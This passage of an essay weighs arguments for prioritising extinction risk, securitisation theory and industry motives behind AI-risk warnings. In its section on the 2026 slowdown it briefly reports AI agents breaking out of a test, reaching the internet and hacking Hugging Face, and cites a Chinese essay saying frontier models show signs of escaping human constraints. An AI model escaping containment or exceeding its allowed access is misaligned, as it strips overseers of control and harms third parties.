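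Defenders of catastrophe prevention can make the good reply that global health charities could not spend $400 billion at $5,000 a life, because the cheapest opportunities would run out. They can also make the good reply that some parts of the package are better value than the average. Shulman and Thornley put the cost of AI safety and governance at up to $10 billion for the decade. At GiveWell's price, that sum could save two million people, as many as a 0.025-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction would save. Such a cut would remove one part in 400 of the danger if AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, but one part in 16 if the risk is the superforecasters' 0.4%, which is a lot to expect from research grants.

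### When present lives favour taking the risk

An argument that counts only people alive today can also favour rushing ahead with a dangerous technology. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a choice between launching a superintelligent machine now and never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

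(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so even a 97% risk of extinction would pass. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend a launch at a 97% risk of extinction. Later versions of the model allow for safety research during a delay, and in them it is often better to wait a few years when the initial risk is high. But about 170,000 people die every day, and if only people alive now count, each day's delay deprives some of them of a chance at a much longer life. If future generations count as well, a delay of a few decades matters very little compared with even a small increase in the chance that they will exist. The two versions of the case for priority therefore lead to the same conclusion about pandemics but can lead to very different ones about how fast to build AI. The 1,400-year figure also depends on the new medicine reaching everybody. If only rich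 countries could afford it, poor people would share the risk of extinction and receive little in return.

### "Big bang, low bar"

A person can take extinction seriously without accepting any of these totals. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) defends the more modest principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Engineers and pilots already follow this principle.

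Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would do more harm. Emergency room doctors treat many people with harmless chest pain as possible heart patients because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Dismissing a real threat of extinction could lead to eight billion deaths, so Price puts the burden on those who dismiss it, including the editors of *Nature*, who urged people in 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday. A scientist who thinks AI poses no such threat may well be right, but has to consider whether the chance of being wrong is low enough when a mistake could do this much harm.

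The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that rubber seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at around one in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough standard for a technology that might kill everyone.

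The principle is sound for deciding which dangers deserve attention, but it can't rank a possible extinction above a harm that is already happening. Wrongful denials of medical care are certain, so they would meet any probability threshold. Once somebody proposes a specific countermeasure, the burden of proof no longer stays on the sceptics, because a mistaken countermeasure can also do great damage. Price recommends working on immediate and long-term risks together and calls the recent polarisation between the two camps unnecessary.

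### Guessed probabilities

Critics object that nobody knows the chance of extinction, so multiplying it by eight billion people gives only a guess at the expected deaths. Price replies that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. NASA, for example, had to decide whether to launch Challenger without large statistical trials of its seals in freezing weather.

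The reply works best where a decision stays the same across a wide range of guesses, and Jones provides a way to check. In the approximate version of the model, spending is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake > 1

Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, half of which spending could remove. The lives that could be saved are then worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Effectiveness is 0.5, meaning that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. If the risk is 0.1% instead, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. Respected forecasters' estimates of extinction risk from AI differ by more than a factor of ten.

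It is even harder to estimate how much a given measure would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley support their 0.1-point figure by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The figure seems plausible, but they didn't measure it. On their most cautious assumptions, the package must reduce the risk by about 0.06 points to break even, so a reader who accepts those assumptions but thinks the package is half as effective should reject it.

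The pandemic measures in their package have better evidence behind them. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. A government could adopt them without taking a position on extinction, and they would also protect people in the next ordinary pandemic.

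### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that more happy lives make the world better and that people should maximise expected value. But he argues that the usual calculations contain errors that enormously inflate the result.

Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut applies to the total risk over a billion years, but people can mostly affect only the risk in their own and nearby centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk per century below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for the coming century is one in six, roughly 90,000 times higher. The cut Bostrom presents as tiny might therefore require a huge and permanent improvement in safety.

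Another mistake is to ignore the other ways humanity could die out. Even if a biosecurity programme saves people from a plague this century, they could still die in a nuclear war in the next. Thorstad reworks a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its original level. The table shows the cost per year of life under the highest risk estimate from each of their three models.

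| Biological extinction risk per century | Original estimate | With total extinction risk at 20% per century | And if the programme only helps this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

Good global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. All three original estimates are below that, but none is after both corrections. If the total risk is only 1% per century, the corrected estimates are much lower, and the programme can still cost less per year of life than global health programmes when the biological risk is high.

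This means that a higher risk of extinction may not make prevention more valuable, though people who think humanity is in great danger tend to assume it does. Thorstad develops this odd result in another paper, *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is worth four centuries of human life at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*, whatever the level of risk, so even removing all of it gains the value of just one century. The gain is no larger when the risk is higher, because a species in constant danger probably has a short future anyway.

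Longtermists usually reply that the danger is temporary. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them, and the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk to 18% is worth about 20 centuries of human life. The same cut is worth a tenth of a century if later centuries also carry a 20% risk. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Accepting it requires a reason to expect later generations to be far safer than this one despite having more powerful technology.

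Thorstad also objects to the assumption that the population will stay near the maximum the Earth can support. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, about three times the number now alive. A few decades of falling birth rates are weak evidence about the next thousand years, but there is also little evidence that the Earth will stay full for a billion years.

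After Thorstad's corrections, future people still give us a stronger reason to prevent extinction than present people do, but that reason is no longer strong enough to outweigh every other concern. If the risk stays at 20% per century, a world that gets through this century's danger can expect about five centuries of life, counting this one. With eight billion people, that is four trillion years of life, about 12 times the years that people now alive have left. On Bostrom's figures, the future multiplies the stakes by about three million.

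### Tiny chances of vast value

Longtermists can still get the large numbers by appealing to uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century and stay there. That possibility alone adds 10,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with about five if the danger continues. More than 99% of the future's expected value then comes from a scenario that has a 1% chance of happening.

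Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough benefit above a guaranteed, more ordinary one. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomical reward. However unlikely you think this is, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Bostrom's 10⁵² lives have a similar effect. Even if the chance that they depend on your next donation is one in a trillion trillion, the donation still outranks saving everyone alive today.

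Price answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny". That is correct about the risk, but a single donor's grant may change the risk very little. However, people often act on small chances of making a difference, as when they vote or fasten a seat belt. Shulman and Thornley's package as a whole has about a one in a thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe, and it would not be fanatical for a government to fund it.

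Fanaticism is hard to avoid entirely. One could ignore any probability below, say, one in a million, but then a thousand measures that each reduce the risk by one in ten million would all look worthless, although together they reduce it by one in 10,000. One could also give extra weight to bad outcomes, as cautious people do with their savings. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew explores how this might lead a sufficiently cautious longtermist to prefer that humanity end sooner, if a long future could contain enormous misery. Few people would accept that conclusion, and it is another sign that calculations about the very far future are too fragile to be the only basis for policy.

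The argument from present lives largely avoids the problem, because at most about eight billion lives are at stake. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth about 80 lives in expectation, less than a programme certain to save 100 people.

### Debts and individual claims

The arguments so far assume that the best policy is the one that does the most good in total. Many people think some duties don't depend on totals. A man who owes his neighbour $5,000 can't keep the money on the grounds that it would save a life if he gave it through GiveWell. If a health agency's software wrongly cut off a patient's treatment, the agency owes that patient a correction, and a state that took a people's land may owe them its return. Thorstad lists such duties of repair among those that might take precedence over improving the far future.

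In *Social Beneficence*, Jacob Barrett notes that political philosophers commonly assume that justice is the first virtue of institutions and comes before doing good. Barrett challenges this assumption, pointing out that people usually start from it rather than derive it from a moral theory. Extinction is a hard case for the view that justice always comes first. If everyone dies, no debts will be repaid, so a government that let this happen in order to pay compensation on time would also fail the people it owed. Preventing extinction can also be a matter of justice, because a company that builds a dangerous machine imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it.

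A weaker claim survives, which is that those responsible for a harm still have to make up for it, even if they find a better cause. A donor who had no part in the harm is freer to choose between causes than the agency or company responsible for it. If a company's product discriminates against job applicants, funding research on extinction doesn't fulfill what the company owes them.

Another objection is to adding up many people's small claims. Suppose one programme will certainly save one patient, and another will reduce the risk of death by one in a billion for each of the world's eight billion people. The second saves more people in expectation, eight rather than one. But without it, each person loses only a one-in-a-billion chance of survival, whereas without the first programme the patient dies. Someone who compares individuals' claims one at a time will therefore save the patient.

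Defenders can answer that each of the eight billion would lose everything if the catastrophe happened, and that the patient has no stronger claim to live than they do. The objection is also much weaker when the risk is large. If Shulman and Thornley are right that Americans face about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe this decade, each person has a serious claim to protection. Comparing claims one at a time may therefore allow large-scale prevention while ruling out letting identifiable people die for tiny changes in the odds.

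### How much is enough?

Cremer and Kemp complain that strong longtermism gives no principled way to decide when people alive today should come first. Shulman and Thornley partly agree. They think the argument from future generations "overshoots" because, taken literally, it could require a government to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation and never leave. They do not think any democracy would keep such a policy for long.

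They propose instead that a government fund every measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, then whatever else its citizens will pay for out of concern for future generations, and stop there. At $5 per American, the second part would come to $1.65 billion a year, which they think would buy extensive refuges. They believe the two parts together would reduce existential risk almost as much as an all-out effort, because the best measures come first and later ones have less risk left to remove. For example, if there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1%. Halving the first chance reduces the total by half a percentage point, and then halving the second reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

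So even someone who cares deeply about preventing extinction has reason to stop spending on it at some point. The arguments support spending more than governments do now, but they don't settle what to cut to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost at most $40 billion a year, around half a percent of American federal spending. The money could come from taxes, weapons programmes, or safety rules that cost more than $7 million for each life they save. It could also come from the patients' appeals office, but the case for preventing extinction gives no particular reason to cut that office.

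## What changes politically when a threat is called existential?

A patients' appeals office could lose its funding without anyone arguing against it. Since the 1960s, political scientists have studied how this happens. Security scholars have studied a different process, in which a government lifts one danger above ordinary politics by declaring that survival is at stake.

### Issues that never come up

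Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got their way in the city's main disputes. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in a 1962 article that this method overlooks disputes that never start. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they use the term "nondecision-making" for restricting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and political procedures. People who can do this have agenda-setting power, the power to decide which problems come up for decision.

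Lukes (2021) argues in *Power*, first published in 1974, that powerful people can also shape what others want, so that no grievance forms. People may accept their situation because it seems natural or they can't imagine an alternative. Nobody has to intend this, since institutions and habits can have the same effect.

Lukes's main example is a 1971 study of air pollution by Matthew Crenson. East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring cities in Indiana, were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962. The company rarely argued against regulation. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", then do nothing. Local politicians guessed what US Steel would want, and for years that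 was enough to keep the issue from coming up. Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. He also found that issues could displace one another. Cities preoccupied with business growth, for example, tended to ignore dirty air.

A concern about AI could disappear in the same way. The organisers of a summit on catastrophic risk can agree that it is terrible when software wrongly cuts off people's medical care, and still say that the problem belongs to the health ministry. A researcher who expects a funder to prefer work on extinction may never submit a proposal about hiring software, even if the funder would have welcomed it. Cremer and Kemp's colleagues who feared offending donors were in a similar position, since people could stay silent because of the donors' reputation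 even if nobody threatened them.

Critics of Bachrach and Baratz objected that an outsider can pick any event that didn't happen and claim that somebody prevented it. Lukes accepts that such claims need evidence that people would otherwise have acted differently and that an identifiable mechanism stopped them. Crenson had both kinds of evidence, because East Chicago showed what a similar city did without a single dominant company. The same standard should apply to existential risk. A summit programme that leaves out discrimination shows only that the organisers left it out. A critic would also need to find a comparable body that didn't organise its work around extinction and did take up discrimination.

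A lack of complaints is poor evidence in either direction. James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and prison camps, found that people under domination often pretend to consent in public while voicing their dissent among themselves (described in an encyclopedia entry by Lukes, 2012).

### From a warning to emergency powers

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School set out the theory most fully in a 1998 book. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they distinguish three conditions an issue can be in. Governments ignore non-political issues, deal with political ones through budgets, laws and public debate, and treat securitised ones as too urgent for the normal rules.

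The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 went through each step of the theory:

1. A speaker with authority declares an existential threat. President George W. Bush addressed the country that evening.
2. The speaker names the referent object. Bush said that terrorists had attacked Americans' "way of life" and "very freedom", so the referent object was the nation and its values, as well as the people who might die in another attack.
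3. An audience accepts the claim. Until then, the speaker has made only a "securitising move", which can fail. Three days after the attacks, Congress authorised military force with a single vote against. In October it passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, by 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate.
4. Exceptional measures follow. The United States went to war in Afghanistan, held prisoners without trial at Guantánamo Bay and secretly collected the phone records of millions of its own citizens.

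Road crashes killed about 42,000 Americans in 2001, roughly fourteen times as many people as the September 11 attacks. They remained an ordinary political issue, which legislators handled with speed limits and seat-belt laws. The number of deaths therefore can't explain why the attacks led to emergency measures and road crashes didn't. Part of the difference may have been reasonable, because terrorists can plan deadlier attacks. But the measures lasted long after the emergency, and Congress didn't end the bulk collection of phone records until 2015.

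Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. A state official who uses the word claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. In this theory, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". That definition doesn't depend on whether the threat is real, so a false alarm can have the same political effects as a true one. Wæver doubts that campaigners for the environment or welfare gain much by calling their causes security issues, since the label brings in the state and a habit of thinking in terms of threat and defence.

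Wæver also explains why claims about survival outrank others. If a state fails to meet a threat to its existence, every other question becomes irrelevant. 80,000 Hours argues similarly that a civilisation can solve its other problems only if it survives. This argument is much stronger for humanity than for a state. When Czechoslovakia ceased to exist in 1993, its citizens carried on with their lives, but after extinction there would be nobody left to do so. In politics, though, the argument works whether or not the danger is as great as the speaker says, because people who accept it will put the threat ahead of any lesser claim.

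Lene Hansen, who works in the same tradition, has criticised the theory for concentrating on the speeches of powerful people, a focus that may help to silence those most at risk. A woman who would face violence for describing her situation can't make a securitising move. In practice, a patient who doesn't know that software decided to refuse them treatment can't make one either.

### Humanity as the thing to protect

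The Copenhagen School generally preferred to bring issues back into ordinary politics. Nathan Sears used its theory for the opposite purpose. His *Existential security* (2020) proposes a security policy with humankind as its referent object, covering human-made dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. Sears uses "existential security" to mean this way of making policy, whereas Ord uses it to mean a condition of lasting low risk.

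Sears thinks that the national security framework could make these dangers worse. For example, a country that builds more nuclear weapons to protect itself can frighten its rivals into doing the same, and a war between them would also threaten people in other countries. Sears also finds serious limits in "human security", which focuses on the safety of individuals. Neither framework makes any official responsible for humanity's survival.

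Tom Hobson, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Olaf Corry admire the attempt but worry, in *Existential security* (2023), that the word "humanity" hides inequality, both in who creates extreme risks and in who suffers from them. They note that colonisers often left people out of the category altogether. People who are counted as part of humanity can also be harmed far more than others by efforts to protect it. In 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave their home "for the good of mankind", so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. It carried out 23 tests, and nearly all of the islanders' descendants still live elsewhere.

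This worry is a reason to ask whom each measure harms, but not to protect only part of humanity. Sears's framework could include a duty to compensate people like the Bikinians.

Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and looming, such as an army at the border, while a risk is a condition that makes some future harm possible, such as the spread of equipment for making viruses. An army can withdraw, but the possibility that somebody will misuse biology never goes away, so exceptional measures against it have no natural end. Hobson and Corry warn that this could lead to "a deeper and wider securitisation than anyone would originally have wished for".

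Their remaining worry is that a global security elite would act in humanity's name from within the existing hierarchy of states, pursuing its own interests while "posing as humanity". The only check in the process the theory describes is that an audience must accept the claim. In 2001 the audience was an elected Congress, which could have refused. Humanity has no parliament, and the nearest substitute, the UN General Assembly, represents governments. So a claim to protect everyone could be accepted with the approval of a few powerful states.

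### A camera on every person

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) proposes the most extreme measure in the literature. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks how civilisation would have survived if anyone could have made them from sand and a microwave oven.

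The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its largest cooperation problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

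An example with invented numbers shows why ordinary policing would fail. Suppose that 80 of the world's eight billion people try to use such a weapon, and that the police have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the police could miss only about one attempt in 8,000.

Bostrom's paper describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings as they come in, and officers respond to anything suspicious. Hobson and Corry call the paper the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical embrace of security can lead. Like Cremer and Kemp, they read it as a case for exceptional measures against the mere possibility of a threat.

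Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. He says it gives a reason for much stronger policing and global governance, but that other reasons might outweigh it. He also warns that comprehensive surveillance could enable a permanent tyranny, and that even building such a system without switching it on creates a risk that somebody will.

These caveats answer the charge that Bostrom simply recommends a police state, but a government that quoted the paper could leave them out. The paper also sets its threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so a surveillance system could reduce the chance of a terrible but temporary disaster while increasing the chance of permanent tyranny.

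If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have to deal with 800,000 innocent people. People who already attract police suspicion would probably have the most to fear from those encounters. The case for the panopticon is strongest if the black ball has clearly appeared and nothing milder would work. Until then, governments can control the dangerous materials, or screen orders for synthetic DNA, without watching everyone.

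### When governments do too little

Fear of emergency powers can also be excessive. Some critics of the Copenhagen School argue that the climate crisis is so dire that governments should securitise it. History partly supports them, because warnings on behalf of all humanity have rarely led to emergency powers, or even to adequate ordinary policies.

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. The talks failed, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025)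 builds on Sears's framework and treats the nuclear danger as still unsolved.

Scholars call an attempt to securitise something on this scale "macrosecuritisation". In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) study the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992, and find that no such attempt has yet succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. A warning that humanity's time may run out implies that the system of sovereign states must change. Policymakers work within that system, so they tend to "eternalise" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Sears also developed a theory of macrosecuritisation failure, which Global Policy's *Two meetings* describes as explaining why great powers fail to deal with existential risks.

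This is similar to Lukes's idea that people accept what they can't imagine changing. A voter who has lived with nuclear weapons since childhood may see them as permanent. So the power to set the agenda can keep extinction risks out of politics, just as it can keep out discrimination or hunger. A critic who uses the idea only against existential risk researchers overlooks how it applies to neglected extinction risks.

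Declaring an emergency can also change little. Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, and the government then set a new emissions target through ordinary legislation. Covid-19 is the strongest counterexample, because governments almost everywhere closed schools and restricted movement in response to a shared danger. But they acted for their own populations. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose, while most people in rich countries had.

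Emergency powers seem much easier to obtain when a nation, rather than humanity, is said to be under threat, so a world government acting for humanity is a fairly remote danger. A more likely danger is that leaders will speak of threats to everyone and then take measures that protect their own countries, possibly at others' expense.

### Official warnings about AI

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has spoken of an "existential threat" from the "runaway development of AI without guardrails", as quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI. According to the paper, existing rules don't treat AI as an existential threat, but deal separately with matters such as discrimination, privacy and consumer safety. Guterres has made a securitising move, but he can't impose exceptional measures, and no body with that power has done so.

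National governments have gone further when the thing to be protected is the nation. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitisation theory to advanced AI, counts American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a successful case of securitisation. Britain turned its AI Safety Institute into an AI Security Institute. Visa limits might protect a country's lead over a rival, but it is hard to see how they protect humanity from a machine nobody can control, and they could make cooperation on that danger more difficult.

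China's government has mostly used milder language. In September 2026, after American researchers warned that AI might kill everyone within a decade, a foreign ministry spokesman called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he wanted the United Nations to lead the work.

*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a blunter warning in November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, it says, AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. A shorter version, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the warning on the journal's website on 27 November.

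The essay takes the first two steps of securitisation, since it comes from an authoritative publication and makes humanity the referent object, but it proposes no exceptional measures. Qing Yuan recommends shared technical standards, room for each country to regulate in its own way, and a start on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Although the essay itself warns of a threat to human survival, it accuses unnamed "individual countries" of stretching the idea of security to cover AI in general and of using export controls to split the industry.

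The warning also suits Chinese policy. China opposes the export controls, and the essay promotes a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Chinese leaders have been through similar debates before, and the book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how security language about humanity, civilisation and nature has affected the country's domestic and foreign politics. The warning's usefulness to China doesn't make it false. But the essay proposes no drastic action, so its sentence on survival is weak evidence that Beijing is preparing any.

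The essay also addresses present-day harms. The same paragraph describes deepfakes and algorithmic bias as threats that have already arrived, and reports AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems in several cities during 2026. The next paragraph cites World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and says that developing countries have little say in which issues are negotiated as a result. This is Bachrach and Baratz's complaint on a global scale. China, as one of the two leading AI powers, has far more say over that agenda than most of the countries the essay speaks for.

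## Does the framing serve the wealthy and powerful?

A warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true, whether that person is in San Francisco or Beijing. Critics of Western AI companies and their donors make four charges, often together. They say that powerful people overlook present-day harms because they don't suffer them, that they profit from talk of extinction, that their ideas descend from eugenics, and that they don't believe their own warnings. Evidence for one charge may not support the others. For example, a chief executive can profit from a warning he sincerely believes, and an idea can be correct despite its ugly history.

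### What comfortable people overlook

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three days later Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on that paper objected in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. The harms they listed included worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

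They also argued that neither technology executives nor academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should settle such questions. They wanted a say for gig workers, artists, migrants who face automated border controls, and the people who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

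The charge is plausible, because people tend to investigate the problems they run into. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, began studying facial analysis software after a program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Gebru showed that commercial systems got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong up to 35% of the time, against less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, point to similar gaps in the data developers use. A typical home in the United States may produce ten pieces of data a minute, while a typical home in Mozambique, where nine in ten people are offline, produces none. A developer who has never been to Mozambique may not notice what is missing.

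The statement went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter proposed watermarks to identify synthetic media, a measure that DAIR itself endorsed, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. But the critics were right that it did not address data workers or discrimination.

Jecker and colleagues suggest that dwelling on AI's dangers may be partly a Western habit. They cite a 2023 Ipsos survey in which nervousness about AI was highest in mainly English-speaking countries and lowest in Japan, South Korea and eastern Europe. Wealth doesn't explain this pattern very well, since Japan and South Korea are also rich.

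Defenders reply that extinction would kill the poor as well, so preventing it isn't only a concern of the rich. That is correct, and in disasters short of extinction the poor may be at greater risk, because rich people can buy shelters. Elon Musk has recommended a colony on Mars as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turns on humanity, and few people could afford to go. But this doesn't settle who should bear the burden of prevention. AI has already helped researchers find two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin. If a broad pause on AI delayed more such drugs, much of the harm would fall on patients in sub-Saharan Africa, where death rates from resistant infections are highest.

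### How a warning could pay

Jecker and colleagues argue that AI companies have a conflict of interest whenever they give guidance on the ethics of AI, because they profit from AI. By the definition they use, a conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest tends to bias someone's judgement about a primary one. This is a milder charge than dishonesty, since the bias can be unconscious. As evidence, they say that most of the 84 ethics documents in a 2019 review came from the technology industry, but the review attributed only 19 to private companies, compared with 18 to government agencies.

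AI companies can profit from hype, because a business may feel it needs a product that might be powerful enough to end the world. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, people have sometimes dismissed executives' warnings as attempts to advertise their products and to present themselves as the best stewards of the technology. Quartz read an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". In another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. That is surely true, but it is also a reason to prefer whichever company seems most careful, and Anthropic has built its reputation on care.

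Regulation can also favour established companies. Suppose safety tests cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. A large company could support the rule out of real concern and still end up with fewer competitors. The effect depends on how the rule is written, because one that applies only above a certain size would burden the large companies instead.

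Attention to future machines may also help a company avoid responsibility for the ones it sells now. In its statement, DAIR objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes software look like an agent, when the people accountable for it are its builders. OpenAI's conduct gives this some support. In 2022, according to a *Time* report published the next year, the company told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, a category that in the EU's law covers uses such as hiring and credit. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI thus resisted a strict rule on existing products and invited one on future products, a combination that was convenient for the company even if it held both positions honestly.

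### The call for a slowdown

In 2026 the companies went beyond warnings. OpenAI disclosed in July that AI agents had broken out of a test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, petitioned the US government to help pace the development of automated AI. On 8 September researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

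Four days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a worldwide arrangement. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him within a day.

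Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, argues that warnings about existential risk from AI can't be marketing, because they encourage politicians to hold hearings and demand pauses just when Anthropic and OpenAI need fast growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. The newsletter concludes that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as advertising. This is a good argument about warnings that lead to restrictions, but a slowdown that all the leading companies join could make those companies richer.

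Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year and spend $8 billion training new models, largely to avoid falling behind. If only one halves that spending, it loses half its customers to the other, but if both do, neither loses any. The table shows one company's annual profit in this invented example.

| | Rival keeps spending | Rival halves spending |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps spending** | $2bn | $7bn |
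| **Company halves spending** | $1bn | $6bn |

Neither company gains by choosing to slow down, whatever its rival does. Both would earn three times as much if they could bind each other to slow down. A greedy executive would want that agreement, and so would an executive who feared a catastrophe but couldn't let the company lose half its customers. Asking for the agreement is therefore poor evidence of either motive.

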